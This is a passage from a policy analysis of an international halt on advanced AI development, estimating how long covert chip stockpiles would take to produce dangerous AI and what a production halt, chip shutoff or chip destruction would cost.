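|---|---|---|---|
| Methods stand still | 11 years | 30 years | 150 years |
| Methods come from outside and triple in efficiency each year | 2.3 years | 3.2 years | 4.7 years |
| AI Futures Project's estimate, run backwards | 5 years | 11 years | 33 years |
| Gan's square-root rule | 3.3 years | 5.5 years | 12 years |
| Interviewed researchers' guess, extended | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | 3.0 years |

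In the second row, the lab itself would need only about eight months, because its methods would improve too.

The 11 years in the middle of the table is close to Alexander's "more than a decade", but it depends on the AI Futures Project's estimate of how strongly research speed responds to compute. Gan's rule halves the figure. If researchers elsewhere keep publishing better methods, the breakout time falls to about three years. Every figure in the table exceeds the 12 months that governments would need to detect, judge and stop a cheater in the breakout rule's basic example. But that example allows six months for detection, and a well-run covert project might stay secret for much longer.

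A long breakout time also gives inspectors more chances to find a hidden project. Suppose they have a 20% chance of finding it each year. The project would have a 62% chance of staying hidden for the 2.1 years that the interviewed researchers' guess implies, a 29% chance over Gan's 5.5 years, and a 9% chance over 11 years.

Plan A includes estimates from two of its authors of the risk posed by covert projects. One gives a covert project about a 10% chance of developing AI better than the top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The other sees a risk of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the legal ones or comes close enough to force them to act. Both think the deal is more likely to break down openly than to be undermined by a covert project.

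These odds don't apply directly to a full halt. Under Plan A, a cheater has to catch up with legal projects that keep advancing, and inspectors have expert-level AI to help them. A halt would freeze the legal projects, making them easier to catch up with. If governments also destroyed 99% of the declared chips, a project that had hidden 0.5% of the original stock would control a third of the world's remaining AI compute.

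One commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* thinks even the median estimate is alarming. The commenter calculates that 1.5 million H100-equivalents perform at least 1.5 million petaFLOP (thousand trillion operations) per second, and that a human brain needs about one. On that view, a covert project already has enough hardware for superintelligence and lacks only an algorithm as efficient as the brain. Nobody knows whether the figure for the brain is right. An author replied elsewhere that people have long tried to design brain-like AI without success, which suggests it is very hard. A covert project would also have far fewer researchers and chips to search for such a design.

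### How few companies make the parts

To add to a hidden stock or replace a destroyed one, a country would need its own chip supply chain, and at several steps only a handful of companies in the world can do the work.

| Step | Main suppliers | China's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | a prototype |
| Mirrors for those machines | Carl Zeiss (Germany) | still well behind |
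| Advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan), about 90% | SMIC, using older lithography |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT, still developing it |

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine uses extraordinarily smooth mirrors instead of lenses. High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor and supplies it with data quickly enough that it isn't idle much of the time, as even an excellent processor would be without it.

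MIRI argues that no outside country could make state-of-the-art AI chips if China, the United States and their close allies all joined an agreement. China is working on every step of chip production itself, but MIRI says progress is slow because the hardware is so complex. According to the companion pages to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replicating the whole supply chain would probably take even a technologically advanced country over a decade.

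### Whether rebuilding would take a decade

The history of EUV lithography supports a long estimate. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, but the first chips made with EUV machines went on sale only in 2019.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen, China, including former ASML staff, had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The government programme behind the prototype had been running for six years, so if 2030 is right, China's first EUV chips would arrive about 11 years after the programme began, with mass production later still.

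This roughly matches MIRI's estimate for a country starting from nothing. But China is now past that stage, and if the reported dates hold, it may be two to four years from its first EUV chips. Its project also had advantages that might not exist after a worldwide dismantling, such as experienced ASML engineers to hire and foreign parts to buy. The prototype's weakest point was reportedly its optics, the part that Zeiss makes for ASML.

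China can also make AI chips without EUV, so its older fabs matter at least as much as its EUV prototype. Voronoi's *Ranked* reports that Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia shipped 2.96 million. Huawei's share was only about 3% of the total, and some of its chips may have contained foreign parts bought earlier. But if a halt closed TSMC's fabs and left China's running, Huawei would ship about 530,000 H100-equivalents a year at that rate, nearly twice what the median covert project, with 0.5% of today's stock, would have.

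The newsletter *Weekly* cites a forecast that Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba would spend $111 billion on data centres and other AI investments in 2026. Chinese companies' known holdings, excluding smuggled chips and computing abroad, grew from about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025. These holdings slightly more than doubled each year, which was slower than growth in the world as a whole. China's companies have therefore been falling further behind in compute, even as they build an industry that could survive a halt in production elsewhere.

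How fast production could restart depends mostly on what survives the halt. If the fabs are idle but intact and their staff are available, new chips could come out within months. Chip companies shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At that pace, replacing 99% of a stock of 55 million would take about three years, and at the higher pace of 2026 it would take less than two. At Huawei's rate from late 2025, China alone would need a century to replace that loss, but only about a year to double the 1% that remained.

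If governments demolished the fabs but left ASML and its suppliers alone, the delay would be several years. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, when machines, trained engineers and designs were all available. If ASML and Zeiss also closed, the delay would depend on whether their designs and teams survived. People who had built EUV machines would not need another 18 years of research. MIRI's estimate of a decade is most plausible if the records are gone and the teams have been apart for a long time, as some supporters of dismantling propose. The estimate also dates from 2025, and AI models have become much better at engineering since then. A country that kept them could use them to rebuild faster.

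### How a stock without replacements ages

If nobody made new chips, the existing stock would gradually shrink as chips failed. Heat wears out circuits and memory, and repeated heating and cooling cracks the joints that connect a chip to its board. Most chips keep their original speed until they break. MIRI counts on these failures to reduce the hardware held by countries outside an agreement.

According to Epoch AI, the exact lifetime of AI hardware is controversial, but many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, because the stock has grown so fast that old chips make up little of it. That reasoning would no longer apply after a halt in production, because the stock would stop growing.

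Meta's training of Llama 3.1 gives some idea of the failure rate under heavy use. Over 54 days, faulty chips or memory interrupted the run 220 times on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. If each interruption involved a different chip, that is about 9% of the chips a year. The share that failed permanently was probably lower, since technicians can often reset or repair a chip, but failures might become more common as chips age.

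| Chips lost each year | Half the stock left after | A tenth left after | A hundredth left after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 45 years | 90 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 22 years | 44 years |
| 20% | 3 years | 10 years | 21 years |

Ageing therefore reduces the stock slowly. At a loss of 10% a year, it would take 22 years to eliminate 90% of the chips, which governments could do at once by destroying them. Based on the earlier estimate of how long agreements last, this one would probably have collapsed by then. Idle chips, such as the reserves under Plan A, would presumably last longer.

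Better software could also more than offset the loss of chips. If a tenth of the chips failed each year while algorithms became 20% more efficient, effective compute would still grow by 8% a year. If efficiency tripled each year, the same failures would only reduce the annual growth in effective compute from 3-fold to 2.7-fold.

Chip ageing would cause a longer delay for a covert project that can't get new chips and has to run for a long time. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, the project with 0.5% of world compute would need 11 years if all its chips kept working, and about 21 if it lost 10% of them each year. Under Gan's rule, the same losses would lengthen its breakout time only from 5.5 years to about 6.5, because most of its chips would still be working when it finished.

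## The economic cost of shutting off AI chips

Governments could stop companies from making AI chips, let existing chips run only existing models, switch off every AI chip, or destroy them. These measures differ greatly in cost, and the most expensive ones don't always lengthen breakout time the most.

| Measure | Added breakout time | First-year cost to the United States | Time needed to reverse it |
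|---|---|---|---|
| Stop chip production | 7 months to 7 years | 0.6–1.5% of GDP | Months, if the fabs and their staff remain |
| Run only existing models | Almost none against an owner who defies inspectors | Up to 1.5% of GDP | Days |
| Switch all chips off | Days or weeks, if the owner can switch them on again | 1.5–3.9% of GDP | Days or weeks |
| Stop production and destroy 90% of chips | 2 years 8 months to 97 years | Up to 3.9% of GDP, plus the value of the chips | Years, or over a decade if the supply chain is gone too |

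The time gains in the first and last rows are for the ten-year task from the section on chips and algorithms, and are measured against a world without limits. The smaller figure applies if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and the larger one if algorithms don't improve. The costs are rough estimates, explained below.

A halt to production is the easiest measure to check. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) points out that rivals need only confirm that nobody is making new advanced chips, which they can do with satellite images and measurements of electricity use. The paper suggests that an early enough halt might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or research. A halt now would probably cause a shorter delay, because the world's stock of AI chips has grown from about 7 million H100-equivalents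 at the end of 2024 to about 55 million.

Letting chips run only existing models would keep today's AI services going and might make them cheaper, since labs could use their research chips to serve customers. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI frozen at today's level would still change the world as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. But inspectors would have to tell permitted work from secret training. Peter Barnett of MIRI writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the tools for this need to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments. If rivals don't trust the tools, they might have to power the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it.

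Destroying 90% of the chips could cost less in lost services than switching them all off, because 5.5 million H100-equivalents would remain. That is a little less than the world had at the end of 2024, when hundreds of millions of people already used ChatGPT, and today's models do more with the same compute. But the owners would lose the destroyed chips, and replacing them at $20,000 to $30,000 per H100-equivalent would cost about $1.0–1.5 trillion.

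### Chips that are off but intact

Breakout time assumes that a group goes as fast as it can, so a chip that its owner can switch on next week counts almost as much as one running today. If a country's breakout time is one year with its data centres running, and it can restart them in a week, switching them off adds only a week to its breakout time.

A shutoff does more to help inspectors. A running data centre might be serving customers or secretly training a model, but if all its chips are supposed to be off, any large use of power is a breach. In the breakout rule's basic example, governments need six months to detect cheating and another six to decide and respond. If they could spot a restart within a week, they would need just over six months in total. That would help as much as adding nearly six months to the breakout time, but only against cheating at sites they know about.

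Switching chips off also stops experiments on them, so algorithms improve more slowly and breakout time shrinks less while the shutoff lasts. Governments could make restarting take longer by removing transformers and network equipment, or by storing the chips in another country. If a restart needed a rival's permission, as under Plan A, an owner restarting without it would first have to defeat the lock or replace the chips. But storing chips in a country's own warehouses, with the power lines still connected, would add very little to breakout time.

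### Lost investment

In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. About 93% came from data centres, or over $430 billion a year at that rate. A halt to production would end most of those sales. The loss to the economy would be smaller, because Nvidia's customers could spend the money on something else.

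Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to simulate what would have happened if this spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. GDP in the third quarter of 2026 would have been only about 0.3% lower, and unemployment 0.1 percentage points higher.

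The effect is small because Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes to imports, which don't add to American GDP. Spending exceeds its trend by 1.3% of GDP, and imports make up about one percentage point of that. Those imports amount to roughly $330 billion a year in sales, and most of the loss would fall on Taiwan and other places that make the equipment.

Ending the boom would also help some American businesses. According to the simulations in Furman's *What If?*, the boom and the accompanying rise in share prices have raised the Federal Reserve's interest rate by about 0.35 percentage points. Lower rates would make building houses cheaper. Some workers would still lose well-paid jobs. The economist Paul Krugman argues that the boom has created few jobs for its size, but Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replies that construction employment has grown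 since late 2022, most of all in the trades that data centres need.

A later halt would leave more unfinished buildings and unpaid loans, because companies would already have invested more. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on data centres, chips and power between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year.

### Falling share prices

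Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of listed US companies since ChatGPT launched, according to Furman. Their shares would fall sharply if governments stopped chip production, and probably also if governments only banned new models, because investors are paying for future growth.

A fall in share prices is a different kind of loss from a fall in output. A share's price is investors' estimate of the company's future profits, so adding the fall in price to the lost profits counts the same loss twice. Falling share prices reduce output only when people react to them. Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute explains that when share prices rise, people spend some of their new wealth, and that this effect is separate from companies' spending on data centres. In Furman's simulation, the effect adds about another 0.3% to GDP.

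If both the buildout and the share gains disappeared, growth in Furman's model would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Furman says this would be nothing like a recession, but warns that the model handles the financial system poorly and can understate effects. A worldwide shutoff would be more abrupt than the end of an ordinary boom. Every AI company would lose most of its revenue at once, and banks and funds that had lent money for data centres might not get it back.

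The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* predicts that even a negotiated slowdown would make the stock market fall, but argues that a managed fall now would be better than an unmanaged one after companies have borrowed much more. It also argues that AI companies as a group would gain, because businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so revenue could catch up while AI companies spent less racing each other. This is a reasonable argument for the rule that permits only existing models, but it doesn't apply to a shutoff, which would leave AI companies with nothing to sell.

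### Lost services

OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. AI use at work is common but often light. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% use it every day.

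Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, much as a shutoff would force them to, in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. In March 2026, the average user would have wanted $124.50, but half would have accepted about $11, so a minority of heavy users accounts for most of the value. Across 115 million users, the average comes to $172 billion a year. A later survey, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, raised the total to $183 billion by July, or about 0.6% of GDP. Official statistics miss most of this value because people pay little or nothing for the tools.

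The true figure could be higher. About 12% of users refused even $500, but the calculation assumes they would have accepted it. People might also want more than 12 times the monthly amount to go without AI for a whole year, and they may have forgotten about the AI inside search engines and customer service. The true figure could also be lower, because the answers are hypothetical and each person imagined giving up AI while everyone else kept it. Someone who uses AI to keep up with colleagues would lose less if the colleagues lost it too.

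Evidence on how much businesses gain from AI is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI's effects on productivity have been small so far and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit. Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. According to The Decoder, he estimates that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the ten-year average, and attributes part of the increase to AI. If AI caused all of the growth above that average, its contribution would be worth roughly 1.3% of GDP, but some of that growth may come from building data centres.

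### A range for a full shutoff

There seems to be no published estimate of the cost of switching off all AI chips today. The closest is in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which puts the cost of an orchestrated shutdown at $16.7 trillion, or roughly 15% of a year's world output. It gets this number by assuming output would fall as much as it did in the first three years of the Great Depression. But its scenario involves decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine, which would take far more dependence on AI than exists now.

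The figures above give a rough range for the first-year cost to the United States. US GDP is about $33 trillion, so each percentage point is about $330 billion.

| Loss | Low | High | Assumption behind the high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.3% | 0.6% | All spending on data centres stops, not only the part above trend |
| Spending by shareholders | 0.3% | 0.9% | The effect is three times as large as in Furman's simulation |
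| Business output | 0.3% | 1.3% | AI caused all the extra productivity growth of 2025 |
| Value to consumers | 0.6% | 1.1% | The surveys capture only half the value |
| Total | 1.5% | 3.9% | |

The total is between $500 billion and $1.3 trillion. GDP doesn't include the value to consumers, so measured output would fall by less, between 0.9% and 2.8%. The range leaves out a financial crisis. US output fell by about 4% in the crisis that began in 2007, and a repeat would roughly double the high estimate. The range also leaves out the confusion of the first weeks, when companies would discover which of their systems had stopped working. AI chips are also used to rank search results, choose advertisements and run scientific simulations.

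The losses in the first two rows would shrink after a few years, as builders and investors found other uses for their time and money. Those in the last two would grow, because the country would also go without the gains that AI would have brought. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will make US GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and nearly 3% higher by 2055. The projection uses early data and predates the rapid progress of 2026, so the gains could well be larger.

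In its first year, a halt to production would cause only the first two losses, which total 0.6–1.5% of GDP. Later, as demand grew, it would also cause a shortage of AI services. A rule that permits only existing models should cost no more than a halt to production, because companies would still buy some chips to serve customers. Inspection would add little to the cost. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that monitoring equipment adds perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of a new data centre.

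### When the price is worth paying

Supporters of a halt compare a loss of a few percent of output with a small fall in the chance of losing everything. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up useful AI capabilities, but they consider these costs smaller than the risk of racing to superintelligence. A simple formula shows how much a halt has to reduce the risk to be worth its price:

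required fall in the chance of extinction = yearly cost × years / value of what extinction would destroy

World output is about $120 trillion a year. If a full shutoff cost 2% of that for ten years, the total would be $24 trillion. *The Loss of Control Playbook* cites an estimate by the legal scholar Richard Posner that extinction would destroy $600 trillion of value. By that estimate, the shutoff's benefit would exceed its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than four percentage points.

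Posner's figure works out to only $75,000 per living person, whereas US regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. Even at $1 million per person, extinction would destroy $8,000 trillion, and the required fall in risk would be 0.3 percentage points.

| Yearly cost, for ten years | Fall in extinction risk needed at $600 trillion | At $8,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of world output | 2 points | 0.15 points |
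| 2% | 4 points | 0.3 points |
| 4% | 8 points | 0.6 points |
| 15%, as in the Great Depression | 30 points | 2.3 points |

Whether a halt passes this test depends on how large the risk is, how likely the halt is to last, and how much of the risk the extra time removes. Suppose the risk is 10% and the halt has an even chance of lasting ten years. If the time gained removes half of the risk, the halt lowers the chance of extinction by 2.5 percentage points. That justifies a full shutoff costing 2% of output if a life is worth $1 million, but not if it is worth Posner's figure. This slightly understates the case for trying, because a halt that collapsed early would cost less. If the risk were only 1%, the same halt would lower it by 0.25 percentage points. A full shutoff would then fail the test at either value of a life, but a halt to production costing 1% of output would still pass at $1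 million.

The benefit is much less certain than the cost. If algorithms keep improving quickly, halting production adds only seven months to the ten-year task, which might not be enough to make superintelligence safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a lab that learns nothing from a pause and accumulates risk the longer it stays at each level of capability. If the lab's compute stays fixed, the pause only adds to the risk. If compute keeps growing, the lab catches up quickly afterwards, and the pause lowers the total risk only if it begins before about month 13 of full-speed development. The supporters' case therefore depends on alignment researchers making real progress during a halt.

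A halt would also delay advances in medicine and science. If governments had stopped AI ten years ago, biologists might not have AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. About 60 million people die each year. If a ten-year halt held back treatments that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, about 60 million more people would die over the decade. That is about 0.75% of the world's population, so the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to save lives on balance. If AI would have prevented only 1% of deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 points. Counting future generations as well would strengthen the case for a halt.

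Much of this loss is avoidable. AlphaFold is a specialised program, and the MIRI draft would let the coalition exempt medical work, whereas a full shutoff would stop medical programs too. A full shutoff would also cost more than halting chip production and banning new models, and it would add at most a few weeks of breakout time against an owner who could restart the chips. To justify losing an extra one to three percent of output over ten years, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by a further two to six percentage points on Posner's valuation, or by about 0.15 to 0.45 points at $1 million per life. It could do so by making violations easier to detect, if governments had no other way to tell what the chips were doing. If inspectors can check the chips while they run, a full shutoff does not look worth the extra cost.

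Each government will also consider what it would gain from a halt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a mutual moratorium can be in a country's own interest once the harm from losing control of superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of dominating its rivals. A leader who expects to win the race and thinks the risk of losing control is 1% may reject a halt that would be good for the world, while a leader who expects to lose would give up less by agreeing to it.

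### Why the cost rises with dependence

The value that American consumers place on AI rose by 58% in the year to July 2026. Five more years of growth at that rate would take it to about $1.8 trillion, or more than 5% of today's GDP. Growth will probably be slower, since the value per user fell slightly between March and July, but the cost of a shutoff could still rise quickly. Consumer surveys also don't measure how dependent businesses become on AI. A company that has used AI for a year can usually go back to its old methods, but after ten years the people who knew those methods may have left.

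*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that once AI is part of power grids, communications and finance, shutting it down could disrupt civilisation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which the AI running a fully automated economy stops working. Nobody could operate or repair the factories, and people would have to rebuild with their own labour, perhaps from a primitive level and amid violent conflict. In Plan A's scenario the economy is largely automated, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the late 2030s. If a shutoff in such a world cost 15% of output for ten years, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by 30 percentage points to be worthwhile on Posner's valuation. Governments that expect larger losses will be less willing to carry out a shutoff they have agreed on.

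If governments wait, they may also need a harsher measure. While existing models are safe enough to run, governments can ban the training of new ones and let existing AI services continue. Barnett points out that this stops being enough once someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe or build another that could. Because a few chips can run a model that took 100,000 chips to train, governments would then have to check what even small groups of chips were doing, or switch them off. The cheapest adequate measure could therefore go from costing about 1% of output to costing several times as much, just as each percent becomes harder to give up.

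Acting early also has drawbacks. Governments would pay for more years of the halt, and they would have to persuade voters with weaker evidence of danger. The agreement might also collapse before it was needed. If it has a 7% chance of collapsing each year and begins five years before AI becomes dangerous, there is a 30% chance that it will have collapsed by then. An early halt is therefore a poor choice for anyone confident that the danger is decades away.

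Some preparations for a halt are cheap enough to make sense even to people who doubt the danger. Barnett wants governments to record where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These steps would leave AI services running and make a later halt quicker to enforce. If they added 0.1–1% to the cost of new data centres, the same share as the monitoring equipment for Plan A, the United States would pay $0.8–8 billion a year, or less than 0.03% of its GDP.
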